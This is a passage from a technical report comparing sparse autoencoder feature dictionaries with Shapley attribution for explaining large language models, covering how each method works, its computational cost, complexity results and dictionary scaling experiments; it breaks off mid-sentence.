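# How Feature Dictionaries and Shapley Attribution Scale to Very Large Models and Datasets

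## What feature dictionaries and Shapley values each explain

Feature dictionaries and Shapley attribution are two methods for explaining neural networks, and researchers now apply both to large language models. A feature dictionary describes the inside of a network. An auxiliary network learns to rewrite each vector the model computes as a combination of a few simpler units from a large set, in the hope that a person can read each unit as one concept. Shapley attribution explains a single output by dividing the credit for it among the parts of the input, such as the words of a prompt. It uses a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a game among its players.

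Either method is manageable on a small model with a short input. For very large models and datasets, whether the methods remain practical to run is a separate question from whether their explanations are still good.

The two literatures also use the word "feature" differently. People who train dictionaries mean a concept or property that the model represents, while people who work on attribution usually mean a piece of the input. In this report, *feature* means the concept inside the model, and *input part* means the word, token or image patch that receives credit.

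### Activations and superposition

A language model processes text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which updates them using the surrounding text. The vector for each token at each layer is called an *activation* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*), and any of these activations can be used to build a dictionary.

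Reading an activation one coordinate (one neuron) at a time works badly because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

The leading explanation is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The assumption is that each feature has its own direction in activation space, so an activation is roughly the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by its strength. A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, so a third can't be perpendicular to both. When two features' directions aren't perpendicular, measuring one feature along its direction also picks up some of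 the other, which is called interference.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were rarely present, it stored extra ones in overlapping directions. This works because rare features are seldom present together, and a ReLU (a function that replaces negative numbers with zero) removes much of the faint interference that remains.

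*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which two features, each present with probability $p$, share a single dimension with opposite signs, so the network stores $f_1 - f_2$. A ReLU readout is wrong only when both features are present. It recovers a share $1 - p/(1-p)$ of each feature's variance, which is about 99% when $p = 0.01$. The best linear readout recovers half, however rare the features are. Recovering both features accurately from one dimension therefore requires both sparse features and a nonlinear readout.

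It is less certain how far this carries over to real networks. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what to generalise from their toy models. Polysemantic neurons are weak evidence on their own. Shi and colleagues point out that rotating the axes of two separate features by 45 degrees produces two neurons that each respond to both. Some features may also not be single directions. Some models reportedly arrange days and months around a circle in two dimensions, though researchers dispute what the circle means.

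### The sparse autoencoder

If activations really are sums of a few directions from a long list, it makes sense to try to learn the list. The usual tool is a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network that takes in an activation $x$, rewrites it as a longer vector $z$ that is mostly zeros, and rebuilds the activation from $z$:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

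The left-hand equation is the encoder. It computes one weighted sum of the activation's coordinates for each *latent*, which is the name for a learned unit of the dictionary, and sets negative sums to zero. The resulting sparse code $z$ holds one number per latent. The decoder then multiplies each latent's number by that latent's own direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and adds up the results. The number of latents is the *dictionary width*, and it normally exceeds the number of dimensions in the activation by a large factor. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

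$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 ,$$

the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the latents' values (the L1 norm). A larger $\lambda$ buys a sparser code at the price of a worse reconstruction. Two numbers summarise the bargain: *L0*, the average number of latents active on one token, and *explained variance*, the share of variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures. Some latents end up never, or almost never, active; these are *dead latents*, and they waste capacity.

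The penalty matters because the encoder has to produce more numbers than it receives. Infinitely many codes would rebuild the same activation, and sparsity narrows the choice. There are stronger algorithms for finding sparse codes than a single matrix multiplication and a ReLU. Bricken and colleagues chose an SAE instead because it scales easily to very large datasets and because a stronger algorithm might find features that the model itself cannot access. They trained their dictionaries on 8 billion activations from a one-layer model with 512 neurons, at widths from 512 to 131,072 latents.

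The loss has no term for concepts or for the model's output, so later tests are needed to show whether a given latent matches anything the model represents. It therefore helps to distinguish *latents* from *features*. *On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) assumes that activations are sparse sums of slightly overlapping feature directions, and proves that an SAE with those directions as its weights reconstructs the activations almost perfectly. But it also gives a two-feature example in which training gets stuck at a worse solution, with one latent active for both features and the other dead.

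### Three latents in two dimensions

Take a layer with two dimensions and three features whose directions stand 120 degrees apart, an arrangement Shi and colleagues use to show superposition at work:

$$d_1 = (1,\,0), \quad d_2 = (-0.5,\,0.866), \quad d_3 = (-0.5,\,-0.866).$$

Suppose training has gone as well as it could, so the three latents have exactly these directions in both the encoder and decoder, and the biases are zero. We then feed in three activations.

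In activation A, only feature 1 is present, at strength 2, so $x = (2, 0)$. The encoder's three sums are 2, −1 and −1. The ReLU sets the negative sums to 0, giving the code $(2, 0, 0)$, which the decoder maps back to exactly $(2, 0)$.

In activation B, feature 1 has strength 3 and feature 2 has strength 2, which gives $x = (2,\,1.732)$. The sums are 2, 0.5 and −2.5, and the code is $(2,\,0.5,\,0)$. The right latents are active, but at 2 instead of 3 and 0.5 instead of 2, because each feature's direction points partly against the other's. The decoder returns $(1.75,\,0.433)$. Its squared error is 1.75, compared with a squared length of 7 for the activation.

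In activation C, all three features are present at equal strength, so their directions cancel and $x = (0, 0)$. The layer would also hold $(0, 0)$ if no feature were present, so no decoder can tell the two cases apart.

Activation A also shows a flaw in the L1 penalty. If latent 1 takes the value $a$, the loss is $(2-a)^2 + \lambda a$. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the loss is lowest at $a = 1.8$, although $a = 2$ would reconstruct the activation exactly. The penalty is meant to discourage active latents, but it also shrinks the values of those that should be active. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes how scaling the encoder down and the decoder up can also lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Researchers usually prevent this by fixing the length of each decoder direction at 1.

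### How newer dictionaries set sparsity

Later designs separate choosing which latents are active from estimating how strong they are. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) uses a *TopK* dictionary, which drops the penalty. It keeps the $k$ largest sums on each token and sets the rest to zero, so the person training it can choose L0 directly. With $k = 1$, the dictionary keeps only latent 1 for activation B, and the squared error rises from 1.75 to 3.

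A fixed quota per token is awkward because some tokens carry more information than others. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) applies the quota to a whole batch instead. With $k = 1$, the batch A, B, C keeps three values in total. The three largest are the 2 from A and the 2 and 0.5 from B, so B gets two latents and C gets none. The average is still one latent per token, and B's error falls back to 1.75. On real activations, one such dictionary used a single latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others.

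A drawback of BatchTopK is that a token's code depends on the other tokens in the batch. After training, it therefore switches to one global threshold. Bussmann and colleagues estimate this threshold by taking the smallest value kept in each batch and averaging over many batches. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the same account.

*JumpReLU*, the design in *Jumping Ahead*, learns a separate threshold for each latent. Sums below the threshold become zero, and the rest pass through unchanged. If latent 2 has a threshold of 0.3, B's code stays $(2, 0.5, 0)$, but with a threshold of 1 it becomes $(2, 0, 0)$. The penalty depends on the number of active latents, so it causes no shrinkage. However, a small change in a threshold usually leaves that number unchanged, so the penalty gives ordinary training no gradient to use. Rajamanoharan and colleagues substitute an artificial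 gradient in a narrow window around the threshold and show that, on average, it estimates the true gradient of the expected loss.

JumpReLU doesn't control L0 directly, so reaching a target L0 takes several training runs with different penalties. Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK on both models they tested, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. BatchTopK also had lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU, but on Gemma the sparsest setting was the only one where it damaged the model's predictions less.

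### The Shapley value

Shapley's problem had nothing to do with neural networks. A set $N$ of $n$ players can form any coalition $S$, and a function $v(S)$ gives what each coalition earns. How much of the total should each player get? His answer for player $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The term in brackets is the value that player $i$ adds by joining a coalition. The fraction in front is the probability that the members of that coalition, and no other players, arrive before $i$ if the players arrive in random order. The *Shapley value* is therefore player $i$'s average contribution over all orders of arrival.

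What recommends this formula over others is that it alone satisfies a short list of axioms. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* lists efficiency, symmetry and linearity, with the treatment of idle players folded into efficiency; most work on machine learning states it separately, as the dummy axiom:

- Efficiency: the values add up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$, so the method hands out all of the credit and no more.
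- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition get the same value.
- Linearity: if the payoff is the sum of two games, each player's value is the sum of the values in the two games.
- Dummy: a player who never adds anything gets zero.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) popularized Shapley values for explaining models, under the name SHAP. The players are parts of the input, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the parts in $S$ are present. Computing $v(S)$ takes a *masked pass*, which is one run of the model with the other parts removed or replaced.

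Consider a model that scores how favourable a phrase is, and the input "not very good". Three words have eight subsets. Here are eight invented outputs:

| Words present | Output |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| not | −1 |
| very | 0 |
| good | 6 |
| not, very | −1 |
| not, good | −5 |
| very, good | 8 |
| not, very, good | −3 |

The next table adds the words in each of the six possible orders and records how much the output changes as each word arrives.

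| Order of arrival | not | very | good |
|---|---|---|---|
| not, very, good | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| not, good, very | −1 | +2 | −4 |
| very, not, good | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| very, good, not | −11 | 0 | +8 |
| good, not, very | −11 | +2 | +6 |
| good, very, not | −11 | +2 | +6 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **−6** | **+1** | **+2** |

The Shapley values sum to −3, the output for the full phrase minus the output for no words, as efficiency requires. Leave-one-out, a cruder method that removes one word at a time from the full phrase, gives −11, +2 and −2. These scores sum to −11, and the score for "good" has the opposite sign from its Shapley value. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) make the same criticism of leave-one-out scores in *llmSHAP*, using a two-player example.

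The +2 for "good" is an average of contributions that range from −4 to +8 because of negation. Alone, "not" contributes −1 and "good" contributes 6, which would add up to 5, but together they score −5. The difference of −10 is an *interaction*, an effect of several input parts together that differs from the sum of their separate effects. The Shapley value splits it equally, giving −5 to each word. It also splits the +2 interaction between "very" and "good" equally, and this example has no other interactions. "Good" therefore gets 6 − 5 + 1 = 2. A model that did not represent negation, and simply added −6 for "not", +1 for "very" and +2 for "good", would get the same explanation.

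Computing Shapley values first requires two choices, one of which is the output to explain. Changing the output can make the question quite different, even though the formula stays the same. Naudot and colleagues score a partial prompt by how closely its response resembles the response to the full prompt. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies models that take both images and text, and scores a set of tokens by how far the set moves the model towards the answer it would give from the text alone.

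The other choice is how to define the absence of a part. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) distinguishes replacing absent parts with reference values from averaging over their possible values given the remaining parts. The two conventions agree in general only if the parts are statistically independent, which words rarely are. Deleting "not" from "not very good" leaves "very good". Filling the gap with words that tend to come before "very good" sometimes puts "not" back. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues use a third convention, blocking the model's attention to the absent tokens.

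Language models usually sample their responses at random, so the same subset can get different scores on two runs. Terms that should cancel then do not, and efficiency no longer holds. Naudot and colleagues restore efficiency by storing the result for each subset and reusing it.

### Gradients as a shortcut

*Gradient attribution* avoids masked passes. It estimates each input part's effect from the derivative of the output with respect to that part, often multiplied by the input itself. One forward and one backward pass through the model give the scores for every part. The weakness is that a derivative describes the effect of tiny changes around the actual input, so it may not predict the effect of removing a whole word.

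*Integrated gradients* addresses this by moving in a straight line from a baseline $x'$, such as an input of all zeros, to the actual input $x$, and averaging the gradient along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)\,d\alpha .$$

The scores sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property that Sarpong and Commey call completeness and that plays the same role as efficiency.

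Suppose each word in the invented phrase has a variable that runs from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). With $n$, $v$ and $g$ as the variables for "not", "very" and "good", the function $-n + 6g - 10ng + 2vg$ matches all eight outputs. Its gradient at the full phrase is −11, +2 and −2, which are also the leave-one-out scores. Integrated gradients from zero gives −6, +1 and +2, which are also the Shapley values. These results agree because the function is linear in each variable when the other two are held fixed. A deep network is not, so its gradients generally differ from its leave-one-out scores, and its integrated gradients from its Shapley values.

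### Two different questions

A feature dictionary describes the internal units at one layer of a model. Once trained, it can take any input that passes through that layer and list the active units and their strengths, but each layer needs its own dictionary. A Shapley explanation describes a single output by ranking the parts of the input by their contribution to it. Each new input or output requires new model runs, or at least a fresh pass through a network trained to predict the Shapley values.

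If a dictionary had a latent that activates on negated praise, its activity at the word "good" would suggest that the model had combined the words into one idea, which the Shapley values of −6, +1 and +2 cannot reveal. But that activity would not measure how far "not" lowered the score. Nor would it show that the model used the idea, since a network can represent a property that plays no part in its output. Showing that requires intervening on the latent and observing the effect on the output. Comparing the methods only makes sense once it is clear whether the goal is to learn what the model represents, whether it uses that representation, or how much each word changes the score. The methods can also be combined by using latents instead of words as the players in an attribution.

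### Four senses of scaling

"Scaling" covers at least four different changes, and they put pressure on the two methods in different places.

A *larger model* has longer activations and usually more layers, so there are more places to put a dictionary. If the superposition hypothesis is right, the model probably also has more features to find. For Shapley attribution, the main effect is that each masked pass takes more compute.

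A *wider dictionary* has more latents for the same layer of the same model. Bricken and colleagues varied only this width, training dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on the same 512 neurons. Gao and colleagues combined a wide dictionary with a large model when they trained 16 million latents on GPT-4. Shapley attribution has no real counterpart to widening a dictionary. The closest is dividing the input into smaller pieces, for example words instead of sentences.

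*More training data* means more activations for the dictionary to learn from, not more text for training the model itself. Bricken and colleagues reported that more data made their latents seem sharper and easier to interpret, and Gao and colleagues used 40 billion tokens for their largest run. Basic Shapley attribution involves no training, although some faster versions do.

The comparison reverses with *more or longer inputs to explain*, where dictionaries scale better than exact Shapley values. A trained dictionary needs one more encoder pass for each additional token. Exact Shapley values need a model output for every subset of the input parts, so each additional part doubles the number of outputs. Three words need eight outputs and twenty need more than a million, while a single image can occupy over a thousand tokens in current vision-language models.

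## Calculated costs as models and inputs grow

Counting multiplications and additions shows in advance roughly how much compute each method needs. The compute for a dictionary depends on the dimension $d$ of the activations, the dictionary width $D$ and the number $T$ of training tokens. The compute for an attribution depends on the length of the input and the number of passes on masked inputs. Both also depend on the model's parameter count, $P$, because both methods run the model.

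### The cost of a dictionary

An SAE's encoder and decoder are matrices with $dD$ entries each, so the dictionary has about $2dD$ parameters (the biases add only $D + d$). Each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, so encoding and rebuilding one activation takes $4dD$ operations. Training also needs a backward pass to compute the gradients, which by the usual rule of thumb takes twice as many operations as the forward pass. The total is about $12dD$ operations per training token.

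That rule overestimates the computation for dictionaries with few active latents. If 32 latents out of 131,072 are active, code that skips the zeros avoids nearly all of the decoder's computation and most of the backward pass. But the encoder still has to compute every latent's sum to find the active ones, so the total can't fall below about $2dD$.

Running the model to generate the activations takes about $2P$ operations per token, again counting one multiplication and one addition per parameter. (This leaves out attention's comparisons between tokens, which add less than 1% for a 256-token input to an 8-billion-parameter model, though the share grows with length.) One run passes through every layer, so it can supply activations to dictionaries at many *sites*, meaning places in the model that each get their own dictionary. Training dictionaries at $S$ sites therefore takes about

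$$C_{\text{dict}} = T\,(2P + 12\,dD\,S)$$

operations.

Storing the activations takes $T \times d \times S$ numbers, at two bytes each in a common format. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov, 2026) gives figures for one layer of Llama-3.1 8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters. Each activation takes 8 KiB, so 1.28 billion of them fill 9.54 TiB. Storing fewer activations and training on them repeatedly cut this by 8 to 64 times with little loss of quality. Stored activations can be used to train dictionaries of several widths without running the model again.

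The alternative is to discard each batch of activations after use, but then the dictionaries can share the model runs only if they all train at once. A dictionary with $d = 4{,}096$ and $D = 131{,}072$ occupies 16 GiB during training, with four bytes each for a parameter, its gradient and the optimizer's two running averages. A hundred of them need about 1.6 TiB of fast memory, while a full store for 100 sites would take about 950 TiB of disk. Training the dictionaries one after another without a store avoids both requirements but repeats the model runs 100 times.

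### The cost of an attribution

For a model with $P$ parameters, a masked forward pass on an input of $\ell$ tokens takes about $2P\ell$ operations. An exact Shapley explanation with $n$ input parts needs $2^n$ such passes, while a sampled one needs $m$, a number the user chooses. Gradient attribution is equivalent to about three forward passes if the backward pass takes twice as long as the forward pass. Skipping the gradients for the model's weights, which attribution doesn't need, can bring this closer to two. Integrated gradients repeats the work at each point on its path, so 50 points take the equivalent of about 150 forward passes, at three per point.

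The method used to replace absent parts can multiply these figures. *Baseline* Shapley values use fixed reference values. *Conditional* Shapley values average over replacements that are plausible given the remaining parts, while *interventional* ones draw replacements without regard to those parts. Averaging over 100 replacements multiplies the computation for every subset by 100.

Sampling takes more compute on longer inputs for two reasons: there are more parts to tell apart, and each pass takes longer. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal et al., 2025) tested budgets of up to $8n\log_2 n$ masked passes, a heuristic scaling. At the upper limit, going from 256 to 512 tokens raises the number of passes from 16,384 to 36,864 and doubles the length of each, so the explanation takes 4.5 times as much compute, compared with twice as much for gradient attribution.

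### When exact Shapley values are feasible

A better algorithm can avoid the $2^n$ passes for some models. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) lists exact methods for decision trees, linear models, Gaussian processes and graph neural networks, among others, and describes exact computation as generally feasible only when the model has structure to exploit.

*On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) shows that if the inputs are statistically independent, computing exact Shapley values is as hard as computing the model's average output, up to a polynomial factor. One direction is simple to prove. The Shapley values add up to the model's output minus its average output, so subtracting their sum from the output gives the average.

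The other direction relies on the fact that the Shapley formula weights a subset only by its size. For "good" in "not very good", the contributions were 6 with no other word present, −4 and 8 with one other word, and −2 with both. The totals by size are 6, 4 and −2, and these are all the formula needs: $6/3 + 4/6 - 2/3 = 2$. Averages can reveal the totals. If each of the other two words is present with probability $q$, the average contribution of "good" is

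$$6(1-q)^2 + 4q(1-q) - 2q^2 .$$

Measuring this at three values of $q$ gives three equations for the three totals. The number of averages needed grows linearly with the number of parts, so the method is fast whenever each average is easy to compute.

Averages are easy to compute for linear regression, decision trees and sums of trees, but not for logistic regression, even though it only passes a weighted sum through an S-shaped curve. Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that computing its exact Shapley values is #P-hard. The class #P contains counting problems, such as counting the solutions of a logical formula. A fast algorithm for any #P-hard problem would give fast algorithms for the whole class, and few computer scientists expect one to exist. Since a sigmoid neuron is a logistic regression, computing exact Shapley values for networks of sigmoid neurons is at least as hard. Shapley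 values for the weighted sum, before the curve is applied, are easy to compute because the sum is a linear function.

*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) shows that the difficulty of computing Shapley values also depends on the convention for absent parts. For decision trees, baseline and interventional values take polynomial time even with some forms of correlated input, but conditional values are NP-hard when the inputs follow the distribution of a finite dataset. For forests of trees, the computation is easy if the forest adds up the trees' outputs and hard if it takes a majority vote.

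Shapley values for sigmoid neural networks are still hard to compute even with a single fixed reference input. The proof uses weighted voting, where deciding whether a voter with a given number of votes can ever change the result is a known hard problem. A sigmoid network can imitate the vote closely enough that the voter's Shapley value shows whether that voter can change the result.

*SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) shows that exact Shapley values can be computed in polynomial time for binarized networks, whose weights and activations are all −1 or +1, if the network's width has a fixed limit. They remain hard to compute for binarized networks of constant depth whose width can grow. This result is little help with language models, which usually get wider as they get larger.

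Sampling avoids the problem by giving up exactness, but approximation also has limits. *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2021) studies logical formulas made of AND clauses joined by ORs. It shows that, under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee Shapley values within a chosen percentage of the truth for all such formulas, or always tell which of two inputs has the larger value. Sampling gives a weaker guarantee, on absolute error, which for outputs in a fixed range shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of passes. An error of 0.01 is only 2% of a true value of 0.5, but it is ten times a true value of 0.001.

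None of these proofs is about transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, although the results also apply to any class of transformers that can imitate the hard networks. The proofs also concern the worst case. They rule out a fast method that works for every model in a class, but a fast method could still exist for a particular trained network.

*Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that uses this possibility. It groups the subsets, calculates limits on an input part's contribution across each group, and splits the groups until the limits are tight enough. In the example, the contribution of "good" lies between −4 and 8 over all subsets. Without "not" it lies between 6 and 8, and with "not" between −4 and −2. Each group carries half of the total weight, so after one split the Shapley value must lie between 1 and 3. The choice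 of split matters, because splitting on "very" first would have left a range from −3 to 7. The algorithm finishes at once on a linear model but still takes exponential time in the worst case. In tests on tabular data and images, it handled far more subsets than earlier exact methods.

### A break-even example

How many inputs would someone have to explain before a dictionary became the cheaper purchase? The answer depends on a fair number of assumptions:

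- The model has 8 billion parameters and activations with 4,096 dimensions.
- The dictionary covers one layer, has 131,072 latents and trains on 1.28 billion tokens, each seen once. These settings follow the largest configuration that Koriagin and colleagues tested.
- Each model pass runs all the layers, at $2P$ operations per token, and dictionary training takes $12dD$ per token.
- Every input has 256 tokens, each of which is an input part. Masking replaces a token with one reference value and leaves the length unchanged.
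- A sampled attribution uses $8 \times 256 \times 8 = 16{,}384$ masked passes, and a gradient attribution costs three passes.
- Operations cost the same wherever they occur. Storage, failed runs and researchers' time are free.

Generating the activations takes $2.0 \times 10^{19}$ operations and training the dictionary takes $0.8 \times 10^{19}$, for a total of about $2.9 \times 10^{19}$. A sampled attribution takes $16{,}384 \times 256 \times 1.6 \times 10^{10}$, or about $6.7 \times 10^{16}$, operations. The two methods therefore take the same number of operations at about 430 inputs. On a chip that performs $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations per second, the dictionary takes about 20 hours and each attribution takes a little under three minutes.

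Dividing one formula by the other shows where the figure comes from:

$$N_{\text{break-even}} = \frac{T}{m\,\ell}\left(1 + \frac{6dD}{P}\right) = 305 \times 1.40 \approx 430 .$$

The first factor is the number of tokens the model reads to train the dictionary, divided by the number it reads for one attribution. The second accounts for the extra compute the dictionary itself needs. For a single site, the break-even point therefore hardly depends on model size, though it falls towards 305 as the model grows if the dictionary width stays the same.

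The break-even point depends far more on the input. For a prompt of 4,096 tokens, the same budget formula gives 393,216 masked passes, and a single attribution requires $2.6 \times 10^{19}$ operations, nearly as many as the dictionary. Dividing that prompt into 64 passages instead of single tokens reduces the number of passes to 3,072 and raises the break-even point back to about 140 inputs. Computing exact Shapley values for the 256-token input takes more operations than the dictionary even if the input is divided into only 23 parts.

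The dictionary takes less total compute than gradient attribution once there are more than about 2.3 million inputs. This figure leaves out the compute for encoding each input, which is one model pass plus about 7% for the encoder. That is negligible compared with 16,384 masked passes, but not compared with the three passes gradient attribution needs. Including it raises the threshold to about 3.6 million inputs.

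### Covering 100 sites

Llama-3.1 8B has 32 layers, so three sites per layer would make 96 sites, or about 100. The following costs are for 100 sites and assume that one set of model runs supplies all the dictionaries.

| | One site | 100 sites |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary parameters | 1.07 billion | 107 billion |
| Operations to generate activations | $2.0 \times 10^{19}$ | $2.0 \times 10^{19}$ |
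| Operations to train dictionaries | $0.8 \times 10^{19}$ | $82 \times 10^{19}$ |
| Full activation store | 9.5 TiB | 954 TiB |
| Break-even with sampled attribution | 430 inputs | 12,600 inputs |
| Break-even with gradients, training cost only | 2.3 million inputs | 69 million inputs |

The total rises by a factor of about 29 instead of 100 because the sites share the model runs. Repeating those runs for every site would put the break-even point with sampling near 43,000 inputs. Training code that approached the minimum of $2dD$ operations per token would lower the break-even point to about 2,400. More efficient training code would help much less with one site, where running the model accounts for most of the computation.

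The last row of the table is misleading if all 100 dictionaries are used on every input. Running their encoders alone takes as much compute as 6.7 model passes per input, more than twice as much as a gradient attribution. The dictionaries therefore require more total compute than gradient attribution for any number of inputs.

### What equal cost buys

At the break-even point of 430 inputs, Shapley attribution has produced 430 rankings of tokens, and dictionary training has produced a list of 131,072 latents for one layer. Masked passes that record every output can explain several outputs of the same prompt. Because the rankings and latents are used to answer different questions, the break-even point is useful mainly to someone who could use either, for instance to sort a large set of prompts by what seems to drive the model's behaviour.

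The latents in a trained dictionary have no labels. If a language model with 8 billion parameters reads and writes 5,000 tokens to describe and check each latent, labelling one dictionary takes about $1.0 \times 10^{19}$ operations. This is roughly a third of the operations needed to make the dictionary, and it raises the break-even point to about 580 inputs. For 100 sites, labelling takes more operations than training. A Shapley value already has a readable label because it belongs to a word in the prompt.

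The comparison also assumes that 16,384 masks give accurate Shapley values and that 1.28 billion tokens are enough to learn useful latents. Neither assumption follows from the arithmetic.

### Does the cost of full coverage outgrow the model?

Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) noted in their review of the field, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, that a dictionary typically has more parameters than the layer it explains, so they expected dictionaries to need a relatively large amount of compute to train. They were unsure whether this relative compute requirement grows more slowly or more quickly than the model. They knew of no public attempt to train dictionaries on every vector space in a model, so they had no measured total.

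The example supports the first part. One dictionary has about four times as many parameters as an average layer of the 8-billion-parameter model, and the 100 dictionaries together have 13 times as many as the whole model. Training them takes about 14 times as much compute per token as training the model did, but they are trained on far fewer tokens. If the model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, at the usual $6P$ operations per token, the 100 dictionaries add only about 0.1% to its training compute. With these settings, at least, "relatively expensive" is accurate per token but not for total compute.

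How much more compute the dictionaries need as the model grows depends on how wide they have to be. If a model doubles in both width and depth, its parameters increase about eightfold, because most of them are in matrices that quadruple in size, and there are twice as many of these matrices. There are also twice as many sites, and each activation is twice as long. If the larger model also trains on eight times as much text, its training compute rises 64-fold. The table shows the effect on the dictionaries under these assumptions, ignoring the small amount of compute needed to generate activations.

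| Dictionary width | Total dictionary parameters | Relative to model parameters | Relative to model training compute, same dictionary data | Relative to model training compute, dictionary data grows with width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | ×4 | ×1/2 | ×1/16 | ×1/16 |
| Doubled | ×8 | ×1 | ×1/8 | ×1/4 |
| Eight times as wide | ×32 | ×4 | ×1/2 | ×4 |

If dictionary width grows in proportion to the length of the activations, the compute needed for full coverage grows in proportion to the model's parameters and shrinks relative to the model's training compute. If width has to grow in proportion to the number of parameters, the dictionaries grow faster than the model. Whether their compute also grows faster than the model's training compute then depends on whether wider dictionaries need more data. The third column also gives the change in the break-even point with sampled attribution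 when the amount of dictionary data is fixed, because the compute for a masked pass grows in proportion to the model's parameters.

There is some reason to worry about the bottom row, because if larger models represent more features, a dictionary of unchanged width leaves more of them out. Sharkey and colleagues describe making dictionaries much larger as a feasible but expensive way to reduce reconstruction error. They also point out that, at the extreme, a dictionary with one latent for each data point would reconstruct everything without explaining any of it. So reconstruction error alone can't determine whether a dictionary is wide enough.

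A *crosscoder*, a dictionary that reconstructs activations at several layers from one shared set of latents, could reduce the work of analyzing a model. It doesn't reduce computation much at a given width, because it still needs encoder and decoder weights for every layer it covers. A crosscoder over 32 layers has as many parameters as 32 separate SAEs of the same width, but only one thirty-second as many latents to label. If features persist from layer to layer, that may be the larger benefit. Sharkey and colleagues suggest a more drastic remedy, which is to train models that are easier to decompose, to avoid the added computation of a separate decomposition.

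## Scaling experiments on dictionary size, compute and data

The calculations above treat dictionary width and the amount of training data as free choices, so they can't show which choices give a good dictionary. The most useful experiments for finding good choices vary one quantity and hold the others fixed.

### OpenAI's dictionaries for GPT-4

Much of the later work builds on experiments that Gao and colleagues ran at OpenAI in 2024. They trained TopK dictionaries on GPT-2 Small and on a series of models that share GPT-4's architecture but differ in size, up to GPT-4 itself. For the GPT-4 series, they took activations from a layer five-sixths of the way through the network. The inputs were only 64 tokens long, which they conceded may be too short to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviour.

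TopK suits scaling experiments because it keeps L0 fixed when the width changes. It also reconstructed activations better than the older ReLU design at the same sparsity, and the difference grew with width.

Dead latents are the other obstacle. Without precautions, up to 90% of latents died in some of the team's runs. Two changes fixed most of this. The team started each latent's encoder weights parallel to its decoder direction, and added a loss term that trains dead latents (typically the 512 with the largest sums) to reconstruct the error left by the active ones. The loss term gives dead latents a gradient to learn from and adds about 10% to the compute. In the largest dictionary, with 16 million latents on GPT-4, only 7% were dead, meaning they had not been active in 10 million tokens.

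### What ten times more compute buys

Gao and colleagues divide the squared reconstruction error by the error of always guessing the average activation. The result is 1 minus the explained variance. For GPT-4, the lowest error they could reach with a given amount of training compute followed

$$L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056\,C^{-0.084},$$

where $C$ is the dictionary's training compute as a fraction of GPT-4's own pretraining compute.

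Because the exponent is only 0.084, ten times more compute reduces the second term of the error by 18% ($10^{-0.084} = 0.82$), and halving that term takes about 3,800 times more compute. Going from a millionth of GPT-4's compute to a hundred-thousandth lowers the total error from 0.269 to 0.237, which raises explained variance by about three percentage points. The next tenfold increase adds another 2.6 points.

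If the formula held at every scale, its constant of 0.09 would cap explained variance at 0.91, regardless of compute. This surprised the team, because a large enough dictionary can reconstruct anything. They tested one explanation by training dictionaries on 768-dimensional random noise. Using ten times as many latents cut the error by about 9% on noise and about 45% on GPT-2 Small's activations. If real activations contain some noise-like material, the error on that part would shrink so slowly that it would look constant, so the apparent floor may be a very slow decline.

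There is also a problem with using this curve to judge dictionaries at all. Wider dictionaries have more latents to choose from on each token, so they can lower the error without finding better latents. Gao and colleagues call the compute curve "arguably unprincipled" for this reason, and they also trained a series of dictionaries until the error stopped improving. For $n$ latents, of which $k$ are active, the error at that point was

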